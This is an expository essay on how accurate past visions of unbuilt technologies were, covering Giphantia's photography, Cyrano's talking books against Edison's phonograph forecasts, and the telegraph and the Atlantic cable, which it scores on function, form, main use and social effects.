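# How accurately people imagined technologies before they were invented

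## What counts as foreseeing an invention

Writers have described many technologies before anyone could build them. Later readers have found aeroplanes, telephones and computers in earlier novels, satires, essays and scientific speculation. The accuracy of these descriptions matters to historians of technology and to anyone deciding how far to trust an account of something that does not exist yet, such as the stories about future artificial intelligence (AI), with dates attached, that some researchers now publish.

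The 1760 French novel *Giphantia*, by Charles-François Tiphaigne de La Roche, contains one of the closest matches, a description of a process like photography. A traveller in a hidden country of elemental spirits sees a raging sea through what he takes for a window, runs to look out and hits his head on a wall, because the sea is a picture. His guide explains that the spirits coat a canvas with a sticky substance and hold it in front of whatever they want to paint. The canvas reflects the scene as a mirror would, but the coating keeps the image. The spirits take the canvas straight to a dark place, where it dries within an hour into a permanent picture, with the shading and perspective drawn by light.

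This is very like photography, and it came almost eighty years before Talbot and Daguerre announced their processes, as Dark Lane Creative points out in a short account of Tiphaigne. But the spirits use no camera, and their canvas takes its picture instantly and in full colour, whereas Nicéphore Niépce, who first fixed a camera image in 1826 or 1827, needed an exposure of at least eight hours and perhaps several days. Tiphaigne also left out the difficult part, which was how to make the process work. His guide discusses what the sticky substance is, how to prepare it and how light acts on it, but the narrator omits the discussion and leaves all three problems to "the naturalists of our days". Thomas Wedgwood and Humphry Davy were still stuck on a problem of that kind around 1800, when they could make images with light but could not stop them from fading.

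A correct description can be luck rather than foresight if the reason behind it is bad. Nobody knew anything about the moons of Mars when Jonathan Swift gave the planet two in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), a century and a half before astronomers found them. His orbital periods of 10 and 21.5 hours were within about 30% of the true values, 7.7 and 30.3 hours. According to daviddarling.info's *Jonathan Swift and the moons of Mars*, the idea goes back to Johannes Kepler, who in 1610 misread an anagram Galileo had written about a different discovery.

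A match between a description and a later invention is better evidence of foresight when the author had a reason for the idea that was connected with what later made the device work. The canvas in *Giphantia* works by a kind of glue that catches rays of light, and the chapter shows no trace of Johann Heinrich Schulze's experiment, which Tiphaigne could have drawn on. Around 1718, Schulze had captured the shapes of cut-out letters in a light-sensitive slurry. A match is also better evidence if the description was precise enough that it could have been wrong, and if the reader did not find it by searching a whole library for resemblances.

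### Visions, forecasts and four things to score

An *early vision* is a fictional or speculative description of a technology written before a working version existed. *Giphantia* is an early vision of photography. An *early forecast* is a prediction about a technology made after a first working version existed but before it was in wide use. A critic who predicted in 1840 how the new daguerreotypes would affect portrait painters was making an early forecast.

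Imagining a technology before it exists is harder than forecasting the effects of an existing one, because the person imagining it has to guess what the device will be as well as who will want it and what will follow. Which of the two someone was doing depends on what counts as the first working version. Photography began around 1800 if Wedgwood's fading images count, but about 25 years later if the image had to be permanent, as Niépce's was.

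Either kind of text can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so each case needs four separate scores:

- **Function**: what a device does for its user, such as carrying words over a distance.
- **Form**: how a device works and what it is like, including its mechanism, size and cost and who owns and runs it.
- **Main use**: what people turn out to use the device for most.
- **Social effects**: what the device changes in work, power, war, family life, knowledge or manners.

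Tiphaigne got the function of photography right and its form partly right. He described a coated surface and a dark place, but his process used glue and no camera, and it produced colour instantly. He got the main use wrong, with no mention of personal pictures such as those people keep of their children. Instead, his spirits cover the walls of an immense gallery with scenes from history, from Nimrod through Alexander to Rome, and the guide uses them for a long lesson on violence and ambition. He describes no social effects, since the spirits keep the technique to themselves.

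In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), the hero wakes in a future Boston where every citizen carries a "credit card" for obtaining goods from public storehouses. The name and function are right, since shoppers take goods away without handing over cash. The form is mostly wrong: the card is a piece of pasteboard that the nation issues once a year, and a clerk pricks out squares on it to the value of each order. The main use is half right. People shop with the card, but the state discourages them from borrowing on it, as people do with modern credit cards, by imposing a heavy charge. The social effects are wrong. Bellamy's citizens have abolished money, buying and selling, and the banks that issue modern credit cards, and each citizen receives an equal share of the national product. The claim that Bellamy "predicted the credit card" therefore rests on a score of one and a half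 out of four, with one point for function and half a point for main use.

### What can be scored in a story

An obvious objection to marking novels in this way is that a novelist doesn't claim that anything will happen. Philip Sidney made the classic version of this argument in Elizabethan England, in *A Defence of Poesie and Poems*. He argued that to lie is to affirm as true something that is false, and that the poet "nothing affirmeth, and therefore never lieth". No child at a play, he pointed out, sees "Thebes" written on an old door and believes that the door is Thebes. The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument in modern terms in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) describes his view that fiction writers pretend to make assertions, without intending to deceive.

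In her introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, Ursula K. Le Guin writes that "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." She meant the novel's people, who have no fixed sex, as a thought experiment about the present, not a forecast of what humans would become. She also criticized writers who do extrapolate. They take one trend, purify it and push it to the extreme, much as a scientist feeds mice huge doses of a single food additive, and the result is nearly always a catastrophe. If she is right, even novelists who mean to predict use a method that leans towards extremes.

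Novelists should not be judged as forecasters, whether or not their machines later appear. But readers can still compare what a story describes with later inventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" seems true in some sense although Holmes never existed, and that a promising way to understand the sentence is to put "in the Holmes stories" in front of it. In *Giphantia*, a coated canvas keeps an image made by light, and one can ask whether any later device does the same. The answer shows how accurate the description was, but showing what the author believed requires separate evidence.

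Sometimes there is evidence that a writer meant a statement seriously. Searle conceded that novels contain serious assertions, and gave the opening lines of *Anna Karenina* as an example. Authors also write prefaces, essays and letters, where they speak for themselves and can be wrong. Tiphaigne's challenge to the naturalists may also be serious, though it is hard to be sure in a satire. It certainly didn't predict a date. According to the title page of the 1761 English translation, the book offers a view of what will happen in the world "during the present Century", but the spirits already have their pictures when the traveller arrives, and nobody tells him when humans will get them.

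### The selection effect

Tiphaigne de La Roche's *Giphantia* describes many other marvels. The spirits purify themselves in a hollow column a hundred feet high. They have a plant that would steady the human mind and a root that would cure scholars of their bitterness towards one another. From a hilltop globe they can see and hear everything that happens on Earth, which a generous reader might count as television or mass surveillance. Yet McMaster University's catalogue record for a 1761 copy gives the book's subject as "Photography", an example of how cataloguers, like other readers, remember the prediction that came true.

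The *selection effect* is the error of judging foresight from visions that people remember because they came true. Victorian journalists had already noticed it. In a letter to The Spectator in August 1847, printed as *Antiquity of the Electric Telegraph*, a reader pointed out how closely an old fancy about magnetic needles resembled the telegraph, then the newest invention. Other journals picked up the passage. The Spectator's *Imagination and Scientific Invention* (20 November 1847) responded to the excitement by suggesting that perhaps every invention had "in some vague form" been imagined at some time. It traced steam back to Aristotle and said that ether and chloroform, then new as anaesthetics, only made real the sleeping spells of Eastern tales. It argued that such coincidences took nothing away from the discoverer, who needed exact knowledge as well as imagination to make the invention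 work.

The writer qualified the suggestion with "perhaps" and supported it with a few examples rather than a count. But if it is even roughly true, finding an old text that resembles a given invention is unsurprising.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that people with no special insight have written 1,000 visions of future devices, that each vision has five features, and that each feature independently has a 20% chance of matching reality. The chance that a vision matches on exactly four features is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or 0.0064, because any of the five features can be the one that fails. The chance that all five match is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. These add up to 0.00672, so about seven of the 1,000 visions will match on at least four features by luck alone. The average vision will match on one feature, and about 328 will match on none and will not be reprinted.

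In 1989, Diaconis and Mosteller named the general principle the law of truly large numbers. As worded in the statistics course CHANCE, the law is that almost any outrageous thing is likely to happen if the sample is large enough.

This does not rule out foresight. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 visions came from people with real insight, and that each feature of those ten had a 60% chance of being right. About a third of the ten would match on four features or more. The collection would then hold about ten impressive matches, three from insight and seven from luck. A reader could not tell which were which from the matches alone, and would have to look at the writers' reasons or at everything else they wrote. The calculation also probably underestimates how common lucky matches on many features are, because it assumes that the features are independent. In real devices they are related, so someone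 who guesses the mechanism will often get the size and speed right too.

### Vague wording and false dates

The 20% chance in that example assumes a fairly specific description. Looser wording raises the chance of a match because more possible futures would fit it. The table shows how the results for the same 1,000 visions change when the chance of a match on each feature rises from 20% to 50%.

| Features that match | Visions, at 20% per feature | Visions, at 50% per feature |
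|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328 | 31 |
| 1 | 410 | 156 |
| 2 | 205 | 313 |
| 3 | 51 | 313 |
| 4 | 6 | 156 |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 31 |

The seven impressive matches have become nearly 190, and nobody has learned anything about the future.

The same text can even be matched to different inventions at different times. Readers in 1847 had matched the magnetic needles to the wired telegraph, and a Victorian magazine writer, in an article archived by Dickens Journals Online, named the missing wire as the main difference. After Marconi sent signals without wires, The Spectator's *Anticipations* (1902) presented the same needles as a close approximation to his discovery, and the missing wire became the best part of the match. In the same article, though, The Spectator warned against twisting some lines by the playwright Calderón into a prophecy of wireless.

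The verses attributed to Mother Shipton, a Yorkshire prophetess who may never have lived, are both vague and falsely dated. Simon (2018), in *Divining the Witch of York*, remarks that the couplet "Around the world thoughts shall fly / In the twinkling of an eye" suggests smartphones to a modern reader, though its author perhaps had the telegraph in mind. Charles Hindley, a Victorian editor, almost certainly wrote the verses. He published them in 1862 and had confessed to fabricating them by 1873. An 1872 newspaper item, Papers Past's *A Remarkable Prophecy*, appeared before the confession became known. It dated the verses' first publication to 1488, the year of Mother Shipton's birth in the legend, and said that everything in them except the last two lines had already happened. Railways, telegraphs, iron ships and balloons all existed when Hindley wrote. Only the last two lines, which predicted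 that the world would end in 1881, were about his own future.

A vision therefore needs a firm date and a text that nobody has improved since. The seven cases that follow meet that condition: talking books, the telegraph, the telephone and videophone, flying machines, atomic bombs, computers, and thinking machines. For each, the early texts survive, along with a good record of what was later built. Some visions came close and others missed badly, so the cases are useful for finding the kinds of error people make. They cannot show how common each error is, because they are not a random sample. Measuring that requires *retrospective scoring*, in which researchers collect old predictions by a fixed rule and mark each one right, wrong, or unclear.

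## Talking books, from Cyrano de Bergerac to the audiobook

More than two centuries before anyone could record sound, Cyrano de Bergerac described a book made for the ears in *A Voyage to the Moon*. Cyrano was a French soldier and satirist who died in 1655. His narrator travels to the Moon, where a spirit gives him two books in cases. Inside, he finds a metal device much like a clock, with no pages or letters, full of tiny springs and machinery too small to make out. To hear it, a reader winds it up and moves a pointer to the chapter he wants, and the book produces the sounds that the Moon's nobility use as speech.

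People on the Moon can carry thirty of these books in their pockets or at their belts, so they always have something to listen to at home, in town, on a walk or on a journey. The narrator spends about an hour with his present, then hangs the books from his ears like earrings and goes out for a walk, presumably still listening. Because lunar children can "read" as soon as they can speak, he is no longer surprised that the young men there know more at sixteen or eighteen than old men do on Earth.

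Reference works usually date the novel to 1657. Curtis Hidden Page, who edited the English text in 1899, gives 1656, as does the editor's preface to a French edition of Cyrano de Bergerac's *L'autre monde; ou, Histoire comique des Etats et Empires de la Lune*. But that preface also dates the publisher's licence to 23 December 1656, which left only eight days to print and sell the book that year, so copies more likely reached shops in 1657. An undated printing may go back to 1650. The exact date matters little here, because Archibald Lovell's English translation of 1687 contains the whole passage, and nobody in 1687 could have altered it to resemble a phonograph.

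Cyrano had a decent reason to think that clockwork could talk. Imaginary Instruments, an online collection of fictional instruments, points out that Cyrano's lunar nobles speak in wordless musical tones, so the book resembles a music box as much as a portable cassette player. Clockwork had been ringing tunes on church bells since the Middle Ages, and a book that spoke in music would be a small and very elaborate version of a machine that already existed. A philosopher in the previous chapter also explains hearing mechanically, saying that a plucked string strikes the small bodies that make up the air and drives them into the listener's head.

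The passage doesn't describe recording, though. The spirit has "translated" the books into the lunar language, and nobody reads aloud to the machine. The narrator mentions the "living voices" of great men, living and dead, but doesn't explain how a dead man's voice got into the springs. Cyrano imagined playback but left out the hard part, much as Tiphaigne did with his light-sensitive canvas.

The selection effect applies here too. Page, writing after Edison, asked in footnotes whether the talking book anticipated the phonograph and whether some glowing bowls anticipated the electric light. In the same chapter as the talking book, people on the Moon tell the time by opening their mouths so that their enormous noses cast shadows on their teeth, like a sundial, but Page didn't link this to any later invention.

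### Edison's list

Thomas Edison built a working phonograph in 1877. The speaker's voice shook a thin plate, and a point attached to the plate dented a moving sheet of tinfoil. When the point ran over the dents again, it shook the plate in the same way and reproduced the voice. In the summer of 1878, Edison's North American Review article *The Phonograph and its Future* forecast how people would use the machine. He meant the forecast seriously, and said he would leave the merely possible to journalists and confine himself to "the actual and the probable".

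The scores in the table reflect whether people later used recorded sound as he predicted, at any scale and on any machine. They are judgements, and a stricter marker would lower several of them.

| Use | What Edison expected | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | People post recordings instead of written letters | Posted recordings stayed rare, but phones now carry voice messages | Half |
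| Dictation | A clerk writes from the recording | Offices used dictating machines for much of the twentieth century | Right |
| Testimony | Witnesses speak into the machine | Many courts record their proceedings | Right |
| Books | Paid or volunteer readers record them for blind, sick and busy people | This happened, mostly from 1934 onwards | Right |
| Teaching | Pupils learn spelling, elocution and set lessons from recordings | Language courses rely on recordings, other subjects much less | Half |
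| Music | The machine is "liberally devoted to music" | Music became the main use | Right |
| Family record | Voices and last words "outrank the photograph" | Families keep some recordings and far more photographs | Half |
| Toys | Talking dolls arrive by Christmas 1878 | Edison's own doll came in 1890 and soon failed, but later ones sold | Half |
| Clocks | They speak the hour and call people to lunch | Talking clocks exist, but few people use them | Half |
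| Advertising | He names it without any detail | There is too little to check | Unclear |
| Speeches | Towns and later generations hear statesmen's voices | Broadcasters and archives do this | Right |
| Languages | Recordings preserve them | Researchers began recording endangered languages in 1890 | Right |
| Telephone | Recorded calls serve as the record of a business agreement | Firms record many calls but still sign contracts | Half |

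Of Edison's thirteen predictions, six are right, six are half right and one is too vague to mark. This score is less impressive than it looks, because the thirteen uses cover most of what anyone could do with recorded sound, and a list that long was unlikely to leave out the important one. Ranking the uses was a bigger risk. Edison called letter-writing and other dictation the phonograph's "main utility" and designed the standard machine around them. He put music well down the article, after books and teaching.

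This ranking affected his judgement of the machine. Edison reported that his assistants could follow whole newspaper columns from the foil without losing a word, and that the only perceptible loss was in the quality of the voice, which he called "a non-essential in the practical application". That is reasonable for a business letter, whose recipient only needs to make out the words, but badly wrong for a song. Edison partly recognised this, since he conceded that quality was the one thing still missing from a perfect reproduction of the soprano Adelina Patti, and he expected to fix it. The words were also harder to make out than he suggested. At the public demonstrations of 1878, many listeners could understand a recording only if they had first heard the speaker say the words, which is one reason exhibitors relied on nursery rhymes.

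Letters by phonograph required both correspondents to have a machine, and Edison himself raised the case of someone in Hong Kong who did not have one. The recording engineer Fred Gaisberg later blamed the failure of phonograph letters on the customers, most of whom could think of nothing to say when they faced the recorder.

### Forty thousand words on a plate

Edison also thought it "a strong probability" that a single metal plate ten inches square would hold a book of 40,000 words. At the listening speed he gave, 150 to 200 words a minute, the book would last between 3 hours 20 minutes and almost four and a half hours. Seventy years after his forecast, the best disc on general sale was the long-playing record of 1948. It was two inches wider than Edison's plate and held a little over 20 minutes a side, or about 4,000 words, a tenth of what he had predicted. The compact disc of 1982 held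 74 minutes of ordinary audio, or less than 15,000 words.

In *The Perfected Phonograph* (1888), Edison presented a new machine that cut its grooves into wax cylinders, and he announced that his predictions of 1878 "are now verified". Each standard cylinder held 800 to 1,000 words, or between four and seven minutes of speech, so the 40,000-word book he had predicted would have needed at least forty of them. Yet in the same article he claimed that he could fit all of *Nicholas Nickleby* on four larger cylinders, each eight inches long and five across. Dickens's novel has more than 300,000 words, so each of the four would have had to hold at least 75 times as much as a standard cylinder.

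By "verified" Edison meant that the machine was ready to do all these things. In June 1888 the public had not yet had the chance to decide whether it wanted them. He still put letters at the top of the list, and proposed pay stations where people without a phonograph could take a recorded letter and hear it. Two of his new suggestions were jobs that the answering machine later did. A telephone subscriber could leave a recording to tell callers when he would be back, and a visitor who found nobody in the office could speak a message into the machine. Edison also wrote much more about entertainment than he had in 1878, and described a person alone in a room ordering a supply of songs, piano music and stories. He was less successful in predicting the social effects, as he thought that people who heard themselves as others heard them would become brief, businesslike and better mannered.

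### Two stories about the end of print

After the phonograph was invented in 1877, fiction writers took the talking book further than Edison had. Edward Bellamy published "With the Eyes Shut" in Harper's New Monthly Magazine in October 1889, according to Author Wars' bibliographic listing, and the French book collector Octave Uzanne published "The End of Books" in 1894. Because both stories were written after the phonograph's invention, they count as early forecasts in fictional form rather than early visions.

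In Bellamy's story, a railway passenger dreams of a world where recordings have replaced books. Valtat (2015), in *Lire les yeux fermés*, compares the story with Uzanne's and finds that both writers worked out the economics in some detail. Bellamy's dreamer visits a shop where most of the people at one counter are borrowing recordings, not buying them. His companion explains that handling wears a printed book, but a recorded one merely turns inside a machine, so the shop can lend it for almost nothing. A professional reader can also record onto five thousand phonographs at once by telephone. Bellamy expected the change to improve people's eyesight and posture. His dreamer also hears a recorded play while still photographs of the actors change on a miniature stage.

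Uzanne has a character called the Bibliophile make the prediction to friends after a scientific lecture in London. In the extracts reprinted in Rough Type's *The end of print foretold*, the Bibliophile argues that people of leisure avoid all the effort they can, that reading tires the brain, eyes and arms, and that lifts have already done away with climbing stairs. He concludes that "phonography will probably be the destruction of printing". He predicts that authors will register their voices at the patent office, speak their works onto cylinders and sell them without a publisher. Walkers in the Alps will carry pocket players, restaurant tables and railway carriages will have libraries of recordings, and a machine in the street will supply Dickens or Longfellow for a nickel. That last idea went only a little beyond existing machines, since coin-operated phonographs were already playing songs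 in American saloons.

Uzanne may not have been entirely serious about all this. The Bibliophile's friends also predict that people will burn down the museums and live on pellets and syrups. Coulthart, in *The End of Books, 1894*, thinks Uzanne was "semi-serious", and Valtat treats both stories as thought experiments that were really about how writers would adapt to a new market.

Uzanne's details were more accurate than his conclusion. People now rent or subscribe to recordings, carry them on mountain walks and buy them from self-published authors. The Public Domain Review's *Octave Uzanne’s “The End of Books” (1894)* faults Uzanne for missing cinema and television, but this seems unfair because, in the French version that Valtat quotes, Edison's moving pictures reach people's homes on large white screens, with costumed actors performing scenes from novels and fresh scenes from the news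 every day.

The mistake was to expect recordings to replace print rather than join it, and people later expected the same of other inventions. The Bibliophile considered only effort. But most adults read silently faster than a narrator can comfortably speak, and a reader can skim a page, reread a hard sentence or find a passage again in seconds. Recordings are better mainly for listeners whose eyes or hands are busy. Edison had mentioned these listeners in a single clause in 1878.

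### How recorded books arrived

Music became the main use of the phonograph within a few years of the wax cylinder's introduction. An 1892 Columbia advertisement in the trade magazine The Phonogram offered about two hundred selections by the Marine Band, followed by orchestras, singers, cornets and clarinets, with comic and Shakespearean recitations near the end. Cylinders played for only a few minutes, which was long enough for a song but too short for most books.

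This was not for lack of interest in recorded literature. In a history of the talking book, Rubery (2016) argues that people dreamed of listening to books long before the technology made it possible. The usual story, which he disputes, is that Edison built a business device and customers later discovered that it could entertain them.

Blind readers were the first to get whole books as recordings in quantity. In 1931 the US Congress passed the Pratt-Smoot Act, which paid for braille books for blind adults and distributed them through 19 libraries. The programme added recordings in 1934. Its discs turned more slowly than commercial ones and had finer grooves, so each side held about 15 minutes of speech. An 80,000-word novel still filled about 15 discs.

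Commercial publishers began with short works. Barbara Cohen and Marianne Roney, two recent college graduates, founded Caedmon Records in New York in 1952. Their first release was Dylan Thomas reading his own poems, with *A Child's Christmas in Wales* on the other side. Longer books became practical only with the cassette, which also worked in a moving car. Duvall Hecht, an Olympic rowing champion bored by the radio on a long commute, founded Books on Tape in 1975 and rented out unabridged recordings by post. His customers borrowed recordings, as most people did at the counter Bellamy imagined. Bookshops took little interest until the 1980s.

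People could carry a cassette player on a walk, but a long novel might need ten or more cassettes, and finding a chapter meant winding the tape back and forth. Only digital players and smartphones combined everything in Cyrano's passage. A phone easily holds thirty books, and its owner can tap a chapter in a list and listen through earphones.

Talking books have not replaced print. The Audio Publishers Association, a trade body, put US audiobook revenue for 2024 at about $2.2 billion, 13% more than the year before. Americans bought more than 780 million printed books that year, according to the market researcher Circana BookScan.

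### Cyrano against Edison

Edison needs two sets of scores, because he forecast the uses of a general sound recorder and, within that, the future of recorded books.

| | Cyrano, on talking books | Edison, on recorded books | Edison, on the phonograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Right | Right | Right |
| Form | Half | Half | Half |
| Main use | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Social effects | Wrong | Half | Wrong |
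| Total | 2½ | 3 | 1½ |

Cyrano gets half a point for form because he foresaw the small size, the choice of chapters and the listening at the ear, but he was wrong about the springs and left out a recorder. He loses the point for social effects because teenagers with audiobooks have not overtaken their grandparents in knowledge, and children still have to learn to read print. Edison correctly predicted that readers would record books for sale in many copies, but he was far off about how much would fit on a plate. He gets half a point for social effects because he expected people to listen to books "where now none are read", which came true for many blind people, but he also thought the advantages over print were too obvious to list.

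Cyrano's passage therefore scores a full point higher than Edison's main forecast, with the whole difference coming from main use. The comparison flatters Cyrano, because he described a machine whose whole purpose was to be a book, which made it hard for him to be wrong about what people would use it for. Edison had a machine that could record anything and had to guess which sounds people would pay for. On recorded books alone, where the two can be compared directly, Edison scores slightly higher.

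Cyrano was most clearly ahead of Edison in imagining that people would carry their books around and listen on the move. Edison pictured listeners in hospitals, asylums and parlours, and the phonograph he was selling in 1888 ran on a battery in a box under the desk. Unlike Edison, Cyrano had no real machine whose weight he had to consider, so he could start from what a reader might like to have in his pocket.

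## The telegraph, from magnetic needles to hopes of peace

Cyrano's talking book was an elaborate version of clockwork that already existed. The best-known early vision of the telegraph relied on a force that does not exist at all. Joseph Addison described it in 1711 in his daily paper The Spectator, an earlier publication than the weekly of the same name whose reader wrote in about it in 1847. Electrical Review's *A Prophetic Forecast* reprinted the passage in 1899, when wireless had made it topical again. The scheme has five steps:

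1. Two friends each touch a needle to the same lodestone, a naturally magnetic rock.
2. Each friend mounts his needle on a dial marked with the 24 letters of the alphabet, so that it can turn like the hand of a clock.
3. They part, having agreed on an hour of the day when both will sit down at their dials.
4. At that hour the sender turns his needle to each letter of his message, pausing after every word.
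5. The other needle turns to the same letters at the same moment, and the second friend reads off the message.

In this way, Addison wrote, the friends conveyed their thoughts "in an instant over cities or mountains, seas or deserts".

The first four steps would have been easy, since sailors already magnetised compass needles by rubbing them on a lodestone. But two needles rubbed on the same stone have no lasting connection, and each points north. The idea of such a connection seemed plausible because many scholars believed in "sympathies", hidden links between things that had once been in contact. A magnet can also move iron through a tabletop, so it was easy to suppose that the effect might reach further.

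The scheme appears in 1558 in *Natural Magic* by Giambattista della Porta, a Neapolitan collector of scientific curiosities. In the enlarged edition of 1589, he proposed using two compasses with the alphabet written around them to communicate with a friend in prison. Daniel Schwenter, later a professor of oriental languages at Altdorf in Germany, published a recipe in 1609 that used exotic stones to link the compasses. The Jesuit Famiano Strada described the needles in Latin verse in 1617, and Addison took his account from Strada.

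Leonardo Garzoni, a Jesuit who studied magnets in the late sixteenth century, and Anselmus de Boodt, a physician at the imperial court in Prague, rejected the scheme. Galileo mocked it in his *Dialogue* of 1632, where a character recalls a man who offered to sell him the secret. The character agreed to buy it if the needles worked between two rooms of his house, but the man replied that the distance was too short for the effect to show.

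The English clergyman Joseph Glanvill came closest to a real prediction. In *The Vanity of Dogmatizing* (1661), he conceded that the needles might not work but thought that some other magnetic method might succeed, and that people might one day confer with the Indies as routinely as they wrote letters. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current in a wire turns a nearby compass needle, and in 1837 William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone patented a telegraph that used this effect to point needles at letters. Glanvill had good grounds for doubting the original needles. He was also right that another magnetic method could work, but he had no grounds for thinking so, because nobody in 1661 knew of any link between magnetism and electric currents.

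### Secrecy and the telegraph clerk

The historian Christoph Sander argued in 2022 that the needles share a goal with the electric telegraph but no mechanism, and that the writers who proposed them cared more about secrecy than distance. Della Porta's prisoner fits this argument, since his main obstacle is the guards. So do Strada's friends, who withdraw to private rooms to talk. Schwenter's version was a recipe for steganography, which means hiding the fact that a message exists.

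The real telegraph offered little secrecy. One clerk had to read each message to send it, and another wrote it down at the far end. On the route between Britain and New York, clerks at several posts had to receive each message and send it on. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, points out that this relaying is one reason news still took about a day after the Atlantic cable opened in 1866. Nickles (2003), in *Under the Wire*, lists espionage, garbled text and expense among the reasons foreign ministries were wary of the telegraph at first.

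The imagined users were pairs of people who already knew each other. Strada wrote about friends, Addison recommended the needles to separated lovers, and others had military commanders in mind. Once a pair owned their dials, they could talk for free. Addison joked that the lovers' dial should carry whole words, such as "flames", "darts" and "die", to save them from spelling. Telegraph customers later shortened their messages in a similar way, using codebooks in which one word stood for a whole commercial phrase, but they did it because the companies charged by the word.

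Most of those customers were in business. Western Union, the largest American telegraph company, sent 5.9 million messages in 1867 and 18.7 million in 1876, according to FRED's *Number of Messages Sent, Western Union Telegraph Company for United States*. In the late 1880s its president, Norvin Green, called the telegraph "the best barometer" of the country's trade. In an interview printed in Electrical Review's *Affect on Western Union by acquisition of the B & O Telegraph*, he said that the number of messages rose and fell with trade except in a panic, when it jumped and then dropped. The number would not have followed trade so closely if most messages had been between lovers.

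The sympathetic needles therefore score one out of four, for function. The form is mostly wrong because the scheme has a dial and a needle but no wire, current, company or fee. The main use is also wrong, and nobody in the story considers how society would change if everyone had a pair.

### The summer of 1858

On 5 August 1858, after several failures, two ships finished laying a telegraph cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. Land telegraphs had been working for two decades, so what people said that summer about the cable's effects counts as early forecasting. Henry Field, whose brother Cyrus had promoted the project, collected many of the reactions in *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph* (1892). When Queen Victoria's message to President James Buchanan arrived, New Yorkers fired a hundred guns and lit up the city, and the illuminations burned down the cupola of City Hall.

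Buchanan replied that he hoped the cable would be "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship" between the two nations. Preachers spoke of an age when nations would learn war no more, and poets promised "One language and one God". The Times of London announced that "the Atlantic is dried up". It said the telegraph had half undone the Declaration of Independence and would make the British and Americans "once again, in spite of ourselves, one people". The Globalist's *Electrifying America* (2001), an extract from Tom Standage's history *The Victorian Internet*, also quotes this forecast: "It is impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist".

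Some of this was ceremony, and it would be unfair to treat every ode as a forecast. But the hope of peace also rested on an argument. One preacher said that August that people who talk to each other every day cannot hate each other. Buchanan was more cautious than his best-known phrase suggests. He also proposed that all Christian nations declare the cable neutral for ever, even in wartime, which would be unnecessary if peace were perpetual.

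The cable barely worked. The Queen's 98 words took sixteen and a half hours to send, according to American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago*. On 1 September, New York held a procession several miles long, and at its end Cyrus Field read out a telegram from London about plans to open the line to the public. The line went dead the same day. The Boston Courier asked whether the cable had been a humbug. There was no lasting connection until July 1866.

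In *Walden* (1854), published before the first transatlantic cable was laid, Henry David Thoreau wrote that Americans were in a great hurry to build a telegraph from Maine to Texas, though people in the two states might have nothing important to tell each other. He thought the first news to arrive from under the Atlantic might be that a princess had whooping cough.

Thoreau was wrong about demand. The cable of 1866 earned £1,000 on its first day, The Globalist reports. The opening tariff was £20 for up to twenty words, so that was at most about fifty messages, but people were willing to pay a large sum for each. Thoreau doubted that the messages would be important, however, and counting them doesn't settle that, so the cotton trade is a better test.

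### What the cable did to the price of cotton

Several forecasters had expected the cable to matter to business. Scientific American's *The Atlantic Cable*, published in August 1858, included a florid passage in which crop news and messages of love both travelled along the ocean floor. Two days after the 1866 cable began working, the New York Evening Post predicted more exactly that the cable would "tend to equalize prices" and remove an element of uncertainty that had damaged trade with Europe.

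Steinwender tested whether the newspaper was right. Cotton made up more than half of American exports at the time, and newspapers in New York and Liverpool reported the price of the same grade every day. They also recorded when each piece of foreign news had left the other side of the Atlantic, so Steinwender could work out exactly how old the merchants' information was. The data cover 604 working days, from a year before the cable to a year after.

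| | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of Liverpool news in New York, in working days | 10.03 | 1.31 |
| Average gap between Liverpool and New York prices, in pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Average exports from New York to Liverpool, in bales per day | 460 | 632 |

The gap between cotton prices in New York and Liverpool fell by 35% and its variance by 93%. An episode from 1865 shows why. Around 30 September, the Liverpool price jumped from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound within two days, as demand from the mills rose and traders discovered that stocks were lower than they had thought. For more than a week, merchants in New York didn't know that they could profit by shipping more cotton. The next steamer, on 2 October, brought prices from 23 September. News of the jump arrived only on 9 October, when the New York price rose sharply and merchants shipped an unusually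 large quantity.

Simply comparing the two years could mislead, especially because the American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin. Steinwender therefore accounted for freight costs and cotton supply, and left out a month when trade had stopped. The age of the news also varied within each year, because storms delayed steamers and the cable sometimes broke. Across the two years, each extra day of delay was associated with an increase of about 23% in the variance of the price gap. The estimate is smaller and less certain when it allows separately for the arrival of the cable, but it is still positive. New York prices also followed the Liverpool price that merchants knew. Before the cable, they tracked the price that had come by ship and not the previous day's price, which had not yet reached New York.

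Steinwender estimates that the gain in efficiency was worth 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of this came from better-timed shipments and the rest from sending more cotton. The estimated 37% rise in exports is less precise than the estimated fall in the price gap, and the study covers one commodity on one route rather than world trade. But the data support the effect the Evening Post had named, which careful measurement could have contradicted.

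Henry Field went further, claiming that the cable had ended the "tribe of speculators" who lived by getting foreign news before anyone else. He also claimed that it saved Americans many millions of dollars a year, a figure he got from one New York importer. Early news did lose much of its value once the exchanges' newsrooms gave merchants the latest foreign prices for free. But speculators found something else to bet on in cotton futures, which are contracts to deliver cotton at a later date. Trade in these futures began around 1868, and contemporaries credited the cable with encouraging it.

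Field also described a use closer to that of the lovers' dials. When a passenger ship was late, hundreds of frightened families could learn by telegram that its engine had broken down but everyone on board was safe.

### From contact to peace

Britain and the United States have not fought each other since 1866, as forecast, but they had not fought since 1815 either, so the cable deserves little of the credit. They also did not become one people again. Closer links can even accompany sharper differences. Johnston (2017), in *The Moods of Modernity*, found that both grew in nineteenth-century Germany as the telegraph spread.

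The wider forecast of peace failed quickly. When the American Civil War began in 1861, telegraph lines had connected the North and South for more than a decade, and the two sides already shared a single language, as the poets had wished. In 1892 Henry Field still called the cable a "minister of peace" and pointed out that the first glad news over the 1866 line was the end of the war between Austria and Prussia, though the telegraph had not prevented that war.

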